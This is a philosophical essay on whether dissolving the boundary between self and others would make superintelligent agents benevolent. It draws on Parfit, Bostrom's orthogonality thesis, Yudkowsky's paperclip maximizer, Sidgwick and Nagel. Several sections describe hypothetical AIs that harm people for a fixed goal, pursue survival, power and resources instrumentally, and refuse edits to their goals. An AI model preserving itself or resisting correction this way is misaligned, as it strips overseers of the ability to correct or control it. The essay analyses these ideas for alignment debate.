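# Dissolving the self-other boundary and agents whose goals are not self-interested

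## The boundary argument and the objection to it

The boundary argument in moral philosophy holds that if no deep division separates one person from another, nobody has good grounds for caring more about their own interests than about anyone else's. The Buddhist monk Śāntideva argued along these lines in the eighth century, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit did so in part in the 1980s. Both were writing for human beings, who mostly start out caring about themselves. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since turned the argument into a prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine will notice that no deep division separates it from others, and will treat them well for that reason. The most ambitious version, the convergence claim, is that sufficiently intelligent agents would come to act ethically whatever goals they began with.

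Ari Astra gives an explicit version of the argument in *Is the Orthogonality Thesis Defensible* (2019), a post on Qualia Computing, a blog about consciousness. Astra assumes that general intelligence requires consciousness, and that all conscious minds ultimately care about how good or bad their experience feels, even if the less thoughtful ones believe they care about other things. Astra also assumes that open individualism is true, the view that there is only one subject of experience, who is everyone. Some smart humans have already reasoned their way to that view, so a machine smarter than any human probably would too, and it would then aim at good experience for all sentient beings. Davey Morse's *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* (2025) instead describes an AI whose basic drive is still to preserve itself, but which has come to count every living thing as part of what it is preserving,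 so that hurting people would feel to it like self-harm.

In standard form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Concern premise.* The agent cares about its own interests.
2. *Boundary premise.* No deep fact separates the agent's interests from those of others.
3. *Consistency premise.* A rational agent gives no weight to a distinction that it knows to be shallow.
4. So a rational agent that knows all this cares equally about everyone's interests.

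The second and third premises depend on the agent's intelligence, since a less intelligent agent might never see that the boundary is shallow, or might see it and carry on as before.

The consistency premise is the least familiar of the three. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce defends it in a set of forum comments, *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). He imagines Jane, who wants a hamburger and ignores the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut, and Jill, who weighs both preferences by their strength. Pearce thinks Jane is irrational, because she can feel only her own preference directly and mistakes this limit on her knowledge for a fact about what matters. Jill can't feel the preferences of the pensioner she will become either, but that wouldn't justify spending her savings now. Pearce adds that his argument doesn't require objective moral truths, because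 Jane already gives weight to her own preference and he is asking her to stop being arbitrary about whose preferences count.

The argument removes a limit on a concern that the agent already has. The boundary and consistency premises don't establish any concern, since an agent that cared about nobody, including itself, could satisfy both and would violate only the concern premise.

The same dependence shows up in an exchange under *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its author holds that personal identity is an illusion, and that a superintelligence would easily see this and give weight to every sentient creature's point of view. A commenter named Carl found the reasoning hard to follow and rebuilt it in five steps: (1) pleasure and pain motivate any mind organised around them; (2) all of people's apparently different desires come down to pleasure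 and pain; (3) reflection on one's desires therefore leads to egoism about pleasure; (4) physics leaves no room for an "ego", so egoism fails; (5) a concern for pleasure and pain wherever they occur remains. The author accepted this reconstruction, with a small change of wording about feelings. Its last two steps modify the egoism reached in the third. Carl then pointed out that programmers can and do write software that has preferences about a model of its surroundings but nothing that works like pleasure or pain.

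### The objection

Carl's remark suggests a general objection, which relies on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants as an end in itself, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final one. A strict egoist has a single final goal, its own welfare. But a final goal can also be world-directed, meaning that one can state it in full without mentioning the agent.

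The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, a capable agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a precise definition. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and one of the founders of the field of AI alignment.) The agent ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If T₁ is the time for which the first paperclip exists, T₂ the time for the second, and so on, then

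U = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

and the agent takes whichever action it expects to give the highest U. The formula has no term for the agent, its feelings or its survival.

Suppose this agent is choosing between a plan that dismantles a town and yields ten million paperclips and one that spares the town and yields nine million that last equally long. Someone then convinces it that no deep fact separates it from the people around it. The new belief changes neither figure, so it still picks the first plan. It is not being inconsistent in the way Jane was, because it never favoured itself and would melt down its own casing if that raised the total. The objection is that an agent with a purely world-directed goal never satisfied the concern premise. It has no self-concern for the argument to extend to others, and better evidence for open individualism would not give it any.

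This objection applies to one family of arguments for convergence. Other arguments don't use the concern premise. They either start from what it takes to have goals at all or add a value premise, the claim that something, such as suffering, is bad regardless of what any agent wants.

The paperclip example predates most of this debate. It appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a superintelligence that wants only to manufacture paperclips and fights any attempt to change that. A LessWrong reference page, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits an earlier mention on a mailing list to Yudkowsky. According to that page, paperclips served as the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he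 meant a case in which people give the AI one goal and its internal processes settle on a different one that looks arbitrary to us. Many readers instead took the story to be about a machine that follows a foolish instruction too literally.

A paperclip maximizer can look selfish because it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. If it still exists next year, it can make more paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats this as a case of instrumental convergence, in which certain means are useful for so many different final goals that one can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. These means include survival, power and resources. Bostrom suggests that for software that can copy itself, preserving its goal may matter more than keeping any particular machine running.

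### The orthogonality thesis

The objection works only if an agent can be highly intelligent and still want only paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Both uses of "almost" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to connect that goal to its decisions, which is necessary for the goal to count as its own. A mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not remain highly intelligent for long.

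The thesis depends more on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit considers the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, though that view would support it. Even if beliefs can motivate action, the thesis would hold if, for instance, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override the motives its beliefs produced.

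This matters for the consistency premise, which is about *rational* agents. Someone could insist that an agent is irrational if it sees that the boundary is shallow and does nothing about it, and Bostrom could agree without giving up his thesis.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) uses a broader idea of intelligence. He argues that a mind that really understood other minds would have to represent their feelings from the inside, and could not wantonly hurt anyone whose pain it felt as its own. Yet he exempts insentient machines, which he thinks could fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding what they were doing. His argument therefore still allows for a paperclip maximizer, though it would not count as a full-spectrum superintelligence. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky responds to definitions of this kind by arguing that if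 an agent can build Dyson spheres (shells of solar collectors around a star), refusing to call it "intelligent" doesn't change what it will do.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and others are so complicated that just consulting them would cripple the agent. Armstrong excludes both kinds and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any of the remaining goals.

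Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with the same impossible resources and some goal G, whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue G as well as possible. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to say that this agent must fail, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to build such a machine would fail too. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, and it is hard to disagree when the goal is as simple as making paperclips.

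Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that an agent that simply wants paperclips can plan how to make them at least as well as you could, without needing a blind spot or distortion in its thinking to keep it pursuing them. If aliens offered you a fortune for every paperclip you made, you would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. You would remember to eat, learn metallurgy, and be polite to people who might get in your way. An agent that simply wants paperclips faces the same planning problem.

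He contrasts this with what he calls inevitablist theses, such as the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. To explain why it wouldn't, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because the result would be terrible by his current values. A paperclip maximizer would likewise reject a change to its goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003, but cautioned that it applies to agents with a definite top goal, which humans, with their competing drives, may not have.

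### Possible agents and likely agents

One can read the objection in two ways, and people in this debate often shift between them. On the possibility reading, the objection is only that a highly intelligent agent with a world-directed goal could exist. If the convergence claim is that it must hold for every sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its goals, then a single possible exception refutes it. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Is the Orthogonality Thesis Defensible* made this version of the objection, asking why any arrangement of transistors that maximises some function of the state of the world *must* maximise one that takes other agents' goals into account.

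But some people who use the boundary argument don't claim necessity. Astra says that superhuman AIs would "likely" converge. Michael Johnson, who also replies in the Qualia Computing post, says that an arbitrary AI would be much more likely to pursue good experience than paperclips, and that how engineers build a system will shape the goals it tends to have. The mere possibility of a paperclip maximizer doesn't refute either claim. The objector needs the likelihood reading to challenge them, on which advanced AI systems will probably have goals that fail the concern premise.

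The arguments for the orthogonality thesis give that second reading very little support. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint and attributes some of the confusion to the wording of Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers. Its author asked forum readers what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about mere possibility. The samples are tiny and the author admits that the first question was ambiguous, so the polls are weak evidence, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. We can't infer how often people will build strange minds from the fact that such minds are possible. Developers mostly want systems that are safe to live with, and they might get them. Or complex behaviour might require consciousness,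 and consciousness might bring a pull towards good experience, which is close to what Astra suggests.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay from April 2026, grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible but disputes that such a thin goal would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. On this view, the agents that win out would value intelligence and their own growing capabilities for their own sake. The author acknowledges that this does not support convergence on ethics. It could still matter to the boundary argument, because agents that came to value their own persistence as an end might meet the concern premise after all.

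Bostrom and Armstrong are more careful here than some of their readers. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to produce. But he also makes a claim about likelihood, that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human-like values. Armstrong says that particular teams will build the first AIs with particular methods and aims, and that for them his thesis is mainly a warning against counting on intelligence to produce good goals. To turn that warning into a probability, one would have to know which final goals those methods tend to produce and whether the goals last. The April 2026 essay names observations that would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets even when the way they represent the world changes greatly, or self-modifying systems that protect whatever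 goals they inherited.

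## Self-interested, self-referring and world-directed goals

Whether an agent satisfies the concern premise depends on what its final goals are about. A *self-interested* goal is a final goal for the agent's own welfare, or how well things go for the agent, such as being free of pain. A *self-referring* goal is a final goal that can't be fully stated without mentioning the agent. Every self-interested goal is self-referring, because "my welfare" mentions me, but many self-referring goals are not about welfare. Someone may want to be the first to climb a certain mountain and expect to hate the whole climb. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. A *world-directed* goal, such as that no child go hungry, can be fully stated without mentioning the agent.

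Mentioning the agent here means picking it out as oneself, the way "I" and "my" do. The goal that everyone be happy includes the agent but doesn't single it out, so it is world-directed.

A short description of a goal often doesn't specify which kind it is. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The goal is world-directed if the AI wants there to be a correct count, whoever produces it, and self-referring if the AI wants to do the counting itself.

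The distinction between self-referring and world-directed goals also differs from the one between selfish and unselfish goals. Parents who would die for their children are not egoists, yet the goal "that my children do well" refers to the parent. The philosopher C. D. Broad called this pattern self-referential altruism, a real concern for other people that depends on their relation to oneself. Broad thought common-sense morality approves of it, since most of us believe we owe more to our own children and friends than to strangers.

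Alex Worsnip's *Eliminating Prudential Reasons* describes a parent who walks for twenty minutes through a storm to buy their daughter a hot chocolate. The look on her face does the parent some good, but probably not enough to make up for the walk. Worsnip also mentions people who care greatly about preserving the buildings of Venice. Their goal is world-directed, and the fact that ordinary people have such goals suggests that they aren't especially machine-like.

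### Whose goal it is and what it is about

One objection to distinguishing self-interested goals from other goals is that every agent pursues its own goals and therefore seeks its own satisfaction. On this view, even a paperclip maximizer is an egoist. If the objection were right, everything with goals would satisfy the concern premise.

*Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), by the English clergyman Joseph Butler, draws the classic distinction between self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, and "particular affections", which aim at outward things such as food, honour, an enemy's harm or a friend's good. Butler points out that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food. The appetite has to come before the pleasure, so the pleasure can't be what the appetite was for.

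Butler grants that all these affections are a person's own. But if that were enough to make them self-love, no creature could act from anything else, and we would need new words for the obvious difference between someone who calmly works out what will be to their advantage and someone who rushes into certain ruin to save a friend or take revenge. Both act on their own inclinations, but only the first person's inclination is about themselves.

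Joel Feinberg, in *Psychological Egoism*, describes the same mistake as an argument that moves from the truism that all my motives are mine to a sweeping claim about what they aim at. Richard Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, explains it by distinguishing the subject of a desire, the person who has it, from its object, whatever would fulfil it. If you help a stranger across the road, the egoist is right that you got what you wanted, but what you wanted was for the stranger to get across.

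Moran argues that part of the trouble is that "satisfaction" has two meanings. A desire is satisfied, by definition, when its object comes about, while a person is satisfied when they feel pleased or relieved. One often happens without the other. People who win fame may find it empty, and people also work for things they don't expect to live to see. A paperclip maximizer's desire is satisfied in the first sense whenever more paperclips exist, but it doesn't follow that the machine feels anything.

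A subtler version of the reply relies on theories of welfare according to which your life goes better whenever any desire of yours comes true, whether or not you notice. The paperclip maximizer's welfare would then rise and fall with the number of paperclips.

Worsnip gives two reasons to reject a theory this broad. If your long-lost son is thriving, as you want him to be, but you believe he isn't, it's hard to accept that his thriving makes you better off. The theory also implies that you can't deliberately sacrifice your welfare for a cause whose success you want more than anything else, because that success would count as a gain to you.

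Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't show that the paperclip maximizer is an egoist. On this theory, an edit that made the machine want mountains to exist, instead of paperclips, would greatly increase its welfare, because the world already has plenty of mountains. The machine would still refuse the edit, as Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill. An egoist who believed the theory would have reason to accept the edit, because an egoist aims at its own welfare. The maximizer aims at making paperclips, and any welfare it has is a by-product.

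Butler also argues that love of our neighbour is no more distant from self-love than hatred of our neighbour is, or love of anything else. Self-love excludes goodwill only by leaving it out, just as it leaves out a love of the arts. Benevolence and revenge are therefore equally disinterested, which people sometimes miss when they contrast selfish machines with enlightened ones. A paperclip maximizer, for example, is about as disinterested as an agent can be, but that does not make it any closer to being good.

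Hume went further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In his view, a preference is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, for instance about what exists, or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Otherwise it is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Hume says it isn't against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He adds that it is also "not contrary to reason for me to chuse my total ruin" to spare a complete stranger some slight discomfort. If he is right, rationality doesn't require an agent to care about itself, and one that gives its own welfare no weight isn't making a mistake that more intelligence would correct.

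Defenders of the boundary argument can use Hume's exception for false beliefs to argue that the egoist's preference is unreasonable, because it rests on a mistaken belief in a deep division between people. This argument doesn't work against the paperclip maximizer, whose preference doesn't rest on any belief about where one person ends and another begins.

Butler also makes a stronger claim, which casts some doubt on the idea of a pure egoist. He argues that happiness comes from getting particular things we want, so a being with only self-love would have nothing to be happy about. Hume later gave the example of someone without vanity, who takes no delight in being praised. Moran thinks this leaves universal egoism either incoherent or empty. If "aiming only at my own happiness" rules out wanting any outward thing, the happiness has nothing to consist in. If it allows such wants, it also allows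 wanting another person's good.

 

Butler makes an exception to this argument for the avoidance of pain. A creature could want its own pain to stop without first wanting anything else. So a strict egoist is possible, though one with a rich idea of its own welfare probably also needs some desires for things outside itself.

### A formula for the two pure cases

A simple formula shows where the boundary enters an agent's decisions. Let V be the value that the agent gives to an outcome:

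V = s(b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …) + cN

Here w₁ is the agent's own welfare, and w₂, w₃ and so on are the welfare of other beings. Each b is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the agent counts the corresponding being as self, so b₁ is 1. The weight s is how much the agent cares about the welfare of whatever it counts as self. N is the number of paperclips, and c is how much the agent cares about them.

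A strict egoist has s = 1 and c = 0, and every b except its own is 0. A paperclip maximizer has s = 0 and c = 1. The boundary and consistency premises together set every b to 1.

Suppose each agent must choose between two options. Option A yields 100 paperclips, raises the agent's welfare by 10 and lowers other people's by 50 in total. Option B yields 60 paperclips and leaves everyone's welfare unchanged.

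| Agent | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist, boundary in place | 10 | 0 | A |
| Egoist, boundary dissolved | 10 − 50 = −40 | 0 | B |
| Paperclip maximizer, boundary in place | 100 | 60 | A |
| Paperclip maximizer, boundary dissolved | 100 | 60 | A |

The egoist switches, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't, because its s is 0. Everything inside the brackets is then multiplied by zero, so changing the b's can't affect its choice. The same would be true if N stood for digits of pi or well-preserved Venetian palaces. For agents with both s and c above zero, the outcome depends on the sizes of the weights.

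The egoist's switch depends on the b's going up. An egoist who decided that there are no selves at all might instead set every b to 0, including their own. They would then value A and B equally, at zero, and have no reason to spare anybody. The boundary argument therefore needs a reason to extend self-concern to everyone rather than withdraw it from everyone.

### The duplicate test

The formula has no term for goals that mention the agent but don't concern its welfare. A thought experiment helps separate self-referring goals from world-directed ones. Suppose the agent has an exact duplicate, with the same goals and abilities, in a different situation. The agent ranks some outcomes, swaps places with the duplicate, and ranks the same outcomes again. The goal is self-referring if the ranking changes for at least one choice of outcomes and situations, and world-directed if it never changes.

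Suppose an egoist is in room 1 and its duplicate is in room 2. In outcome X, whoever is in room 1 has a pleasant year and whoever is in room 2 has a painful one. Outcome Y is the reverse. The egoist would prefer X if it were in room 1 and Y if it were in room 2, so its goal is self-referring. A paperclip maximizer ranks X and Y by the number of paperclips in each, so its ranking is the same in either room.

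An agent could also want to make paperclips *itself*. In outcome X, the machine in room 1 makes 100 paperclips and the machine in room 2 makes none. In outcome Y, the machine in room 1 makes none and the machine in room 2 makes 120. This agent prefers X if it is the machine in room 1 and Y if it is the machine in room 2. An ordinary paperclip maximizer prefers Y in either room. The goal of making the paperclips oneself is therefore self-referring, even though it doesn't concern the agent's welfare.

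Dissolving the boundary makes this agent care about how many paperclips everyone makes, whereas under the boundary argument it should come to care about other people's welfare. Let n₁ be the number of paperclips the agent makes, n₂ the number the next being makes, and so on. The agent wants to maximize b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + …, where each b is the weight it gives to that being's paperclips. Dissolving the boundary sets every b to 1, so the sum becomes the total number of paperclips everyone makes. The agent no longer cares who makes them and is very close to an ordinary paperclip maximizer. Removing the boundary extends the self-referring goal to other beings, and this produces concern for their welfare only if the goal was about welfare to begin with.

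A patriot is a trickier case because the result depends on where the duplicate lives. If both live in the same country, swapping places changes nothing the patriot cares about. But suppose the duplicate lives in a second country just like the first, and the harvest fails in one of them. A patriot who wants "my country" to flourish will want the harvest to succeed in whichever country they belong to after the swap. That goal is self-referring, and if everyone counted as me, every country would presumably count as mine. A patriot who is attached to France in particular, however, will still want France to flourish after moving into the duplicate's life abroad. This goal is world-directed, and learning that no deep fact separates the patriot from foreigners gives the patriot no reason to change it.

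An AI that seeks its own reward signal is harder to classify, because its goal could be self-referring or world-directed. In training, a reward signal is a number that measures how well the system has done, and a system might come to want high numbers for their own sake. Suppose it wants the signal in its own channel to be high. If it swapped places with a duplicate on another machine, it would want the other machine's signal to be high instead, so the goal is self-referring. But it might want a high number in one particular register of one particular computer. It would still want that if it were moved to another machine, so the goal is world-directed. As long as the register and the channel are the same piece of hardware, the two systems could behave identically, and one would have to copy or move them to tell them apart.

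It's also unclear whether a self-referring reward-seeker is self-interested. If a high reward signal feels good to the system, it is close to an egoist about pleasure, and dissolving the boundary could lead it to care about everyone's pleasure. If the signal is only a number, the widened goal is high numbers in every reward channel. Humans don't have such channels in any obvious sense, so the change might not benefit them at all.

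An agent's goal can refer to the agent even if the agent can't represent itself. AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser that Armstrong used in his defence of the orthogonality thesis, is an example. We have to mention AIXI to state its goal, but a commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* points out that AIXI considers only hypotheses that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI itself. None of its hypotheses can therefore contain an accurate model of AIXI, so it can't represent itself as one thing among others. It couldn't come to believe that no deep fact separates it from other people, because it can't represent both itself and them.

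Another commenter in that discussion gives an example of a goal that concerns more than his own perceptions. He could care about the number of ducks in a pond near where he grew up, even though he can't see the pond. This differs from wanting to *believe* there are many ducks, which he could achieve with drugs. Similarly, a broken sensor that shows a billion paperclips would satisfy an agent that wants only that reading, but not a paperclip maximizer.

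### Where selfish values come from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on decision theory, asks how selfishness is possible. People seem to care about themselves more than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain that would direct this care to the right person. One commenter sees no mystery, because each person is connected only to their own nervous system and feels only their own pleasures and pains. Wei Dai accepts this as one possible design for a selfish agent and describes two more.

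In the first design, the agent values its own perceptions, as AIXI does. In the second, it has a fixed goal about the state of the world, and the goal includes a description of the agent detailed enough to identify it. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, until it cares only about itself.

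Agents that value their perceptions and agents whose concern narrows in this way have the same problem, which is that they would want to change their own values. Wei Dai illustrates this with the counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a larger sum, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, both kinds of agent would want to be someone who pays, but once they see tails, paying gets them nothing, so they refuse.

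In a case from the comments, you are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, you are equally likely to find yourself as either copy. If the chooser takes the one unit, you can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units. If it gives the other copy two units, you can expect 0.5 × 2 = 1. So even if you are an egoist, you want the chooser to be generous. But if the chooser is also an egoist, it will take the one unit, because it gets nothing by giving. An egoist who foresees this has a reason to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

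Copies of a paperclip maximizer share the same goal, because "paperclips" means the same thing to each of them. If one copy can either make one paperclip or let the other copy make two, it will let the other copy make two, as the original would have wanted. Copies of a self-interested agent can have conflicting goals, since each copy uses "me" to refer to itself. This difference matters in practice for software that can copy itself.

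Wei Dai suggests that an AI whose concern has narrowed to itself would solve its problem by freezing its current values, with a fixed description of itself written into the goal. If that description fits only the original machine, then after copying, both machines work for the original's benefit, and the copy gets nothing out of it. The goal also counts as world-directed under the duplicate test, because it favours a particular individual whatever position the agent is in. A commenter makes the related point that an agent could have the goal of caring about one individual's welfare without being that individual.

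The boundary argument has less force against an egoist that edits itself in this way. The agent's goal no longer depends on the thought that this individual is *me*, so learning that "me" marks no deep division doesn't undermine it. Pearce could still object that favouring one being's welfare over another's is arbitrary when the two don't differ in any way that matters. But that objection uses only the consistency premise, and the agent might answer that it needs no reason to favour this individual, just as a paperclip maximizer needs none to favour paperclips.

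Wei Dai thinks that a human, unlike such an AI, could decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and restore their earlier values. Someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. This conclusion is similar to that of the boundary argument, but it depends on Wei Dai's assumption that the agent cared about everyone at the start. An agent that started out caring only about paperclips would go back to caring only about paperclips.

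According to another comment, selfish people may not have selfish values. Perhaps they care about everyone's experiences but act on an unspoken false assumption that other people's are less real. In the formula, the question is whether a low b expresses a belief or a preference. Good evidence should raise b if it is a belief, but if it is a preference, the egoist can accept all the evidence and remain selfish, unless they also accept the consistency premise.

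The commenter then extends this kind of redescription to a paperclip maximizer, which one could describe as an agent that really wants staples but has a built-in, unexamined belief that making paperclips is the best way to get them. Which description fits better would depend on how the agent works inside, and the commenter suspects that choosing between them also involves a moral judgment on our part. If someone could correct the supposed belief, the agent's response would provide a partial test. The belief would explain nothing if the agent kept making paperclips, but if it began making staples, that would be a reason to think it had wanted staples all along.

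## From prudence to concern for others: Sidgwick, Nagel and Parfit

Most people care about their own future without being argued into it. Philosophers call this concern prudence when it is reasonable, and Henry Sidgwick, Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit all asked whether someone who has it can defend putting themselves first. Each of their arguments relies on a concern that the reader already has. In the numbered versions below, the premise that supplies this concern is labelled "motive".

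### Sidgwick's two egoists

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick asks whether anyone could prove utilitarianism to a person who doesn't already accept it. Utilitarianism is the view that we ought to aim at the greatest total happiness. The difficulty, he thought, is that if we grant the egoist's principle, we can't then overrule it, and if we don't grant it, we aren't really arguing with the egoist. His solution was to accept the principle up to a point and then show that it needs a wider one to complete it. Whether this works depends on exactly what the egoist has claimed.

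Sidgwick thinks nobody can argue an egoist into utilitarianism if the egoist claims only that he ought to seek his own happiness, because nobody can prove that the difference between his happiness and other people's isn't all-important for him. A utilitarian can still point out that kind people tend to have friends and cheats tend to get caught. But that gives the egoist a reason to care about other people's happiness only as a means to his own, and he would stop caring once it no longer made him happier.

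Another egoist says that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because he thinks nature designed him to seek it. Sidgwick can argue with him:

1. My happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not only good for me. *(Motive)*
2. From that point of view, my happiness is no more important than the equal happiness of anyone else.
3. A reasonable agent aims at whatever is good from that point of view.
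4. So a reasonable agent aims at everyone's happiness.

The third premise tells an agent to aim at the good, but only the first puts happiness among the good things.

None of these steps requires the boundary between people to be shallow, and Sidgwick thought it was deep. In the last chapter of the book, he writes that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between individuals is "real and fundamental". I am concerned with how my own life goes in a way that I'm not concerned with yours, and he couldn't see how to prove that this difference shouldn't decide what I ultimately aim at. So the boundary protects the egoist who makes the modest claim, but is irrelevant to the one who makes the ambitious claim. Dissolving it would take away the modest egoist's best defence, but he would still need a reason to care about more people instead of caring less about himself.

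G. E. Moore thought the modest egoist's position made no sense. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he calls it absurd to conclude that egoism is rational and complains that Sidgwick never defines "for him all-important". If nothing can be good merely for one person, then anyone who calls their own happiness good is making the ambitious claim, even if unintentionally.

A paperclip maximizer could take either egoist's position. If it says only "I will make paperclips", Sidgwick has no argument to offer it. Moore's complaint doesn't apply either, because the maximizer never said that paperclips were good *for it*. If it says instead that paperclips are good from the point of view of the universe, we can replace happiness with paperclips in the four steps. The conclusion is then that a reasonable agent cares equally about all paperclips, whoever owns them, which the maximizer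 already does.

To persuade a paperclip maximizer to promote happiness, Sidgwick would have to convince it that paperclips aren't good in themselves. He argues for something like this elsewhere in the book, where he claims that nothing is ultimately desirable apart from the consciousness that goes with it. But this is a value premise, which he supports by appealing to the considered judgment of reflective people. It doesn't follow from anything an egoist or a paperclip maximizer has already accepted.

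Sidgwick could reply that he never promised more. He admits that an egoist can escape the proof by declining to make the ambitious claim. He also says that for people who already accept other moral rules, such as truthfulness, the argument shows only that benevolence is one moral axiom among others. He thought that someone who finds benevolence self-evident may still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, as he did himself, so he was not predicting that every intelligent being would become benevolent.

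### Nagel and the impersonal standpoint

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) tries to rule out the egoist response that Sidgwick left open. Its argument is about reasons for action, the considerations that count in favour of doing something. An *agent-neutral* reason holds for everyone and makes no essential reference to the person who has it. "It would stop a child's pain" is agent-neutral if it gives anyone who could help a reason to help. An *agent-relative* reason may hold for one person and nobody else. For an egoist, "it would stop *my* pain" is agent-relative. Nagel originally called the two kinds objective and subjective, and Parfit introduced the newer names.

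By pure altruism, according to *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter on his theory, Nagel means that one person's interest in itself gives another person a reason to act. Suppose Ruth has toothache and a bottle of painkillers. She thinks, "I have a reason to take one, because it will stop my pain." She can also describe the same scene impersonally, as a world with many people in it, one of whom is Ruth, without marking any of them as "me". Nagel's argument then goes roughly like this:

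1. I have a reason to stop my pain. *(Motive)*
2. I am one person among others who are equally real.
3. So whatever I judge about myself from the inside, I must be able to judge in the same sense about that person from the outside.
4. To judge that someone has a reason is partly to accept a justification for wanting the thing done.
5. From the outside, "Ruth has a reason to promote Ruth's interests" doesn't justify anyone but Ruth in wanting her pain to stop. "There is a reason for this pain to stop" justifies everyone in wanting it.
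6. So my reason must be agent-neutral. My pain gives everyone a reason to stop it, and everyone else's pain gives me one.

If Ruth accepts only agent-relative reasons, her judgment about her own pain loses its force as soon as she thinks of herself as one person among many. Nagel regards this as a form of solipsism, as if she were the only real subject. Korsgaard likewise traces his argument to the idea of oneself as one person among others who are equally real. This differs from open individualism because Ruth can be completely separate from other people, and the second premise requires other people to exist. She only has to give up the thought that being Ruth is a special fact about the world.

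Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, reports that Nicholas Sturgeon refuted the argument in 1974 and that Nagel then abandoned it. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, holds that any argument of this kind must fail. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments in Nagel's work for the claim that a reason to end my pain is a reason for everyone, and concluded that all but one "fail utterly". The fourth premise looks especially weak. An egoist can look at Ruth from the outside and agree that she has a reason to take the painkiller, but deny that this commits anyone else to wanting her to take it.

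Thomas tries to defend the conclusion with a thought experiment about an impersonal being that knows every fact, including what it is like to be each person, and controls everyone's actions. This being has no reason to make person A favour A over person B. It then enters A's mind and thinks, "I am A." According to Thomas, it has learned nothing, because it already knew that A feels like A, so "because it's mine" can't give A a reason that the being lacked. I doubt this would persuade many egoists, since wanting your own pain to stop doesn't seem to depend on learning anything.

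Thomas himself points out a larger gap in the thought experiment. Having no reason to favour anyone's interests is different from having a reason to promote everyone's. He adds in a footnote that nothing so far supports the principle that decisions should promote interests. An omniscient being could therefore favour nobody and still pursue a goal unrelated to anyone's interests, such as making paperclips.

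Nagel's own argument has the same problem. A paperclip maximizer bends wire because there would then be more paperclips. This reason doesn't refer to the maximizer, so it is already agent-neutral in form, and it stays the same when the maximizer views itself from the outside. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, Nagel's thesis is that if an end is a genuine value, everyone has a reason to promote it. A maximizer that regarded paperclips as a genuine value would conclude that everyone has a reason to make them. It might think that people who use their wire for fences are making a mistake, but it would have no new reason to care about those people.

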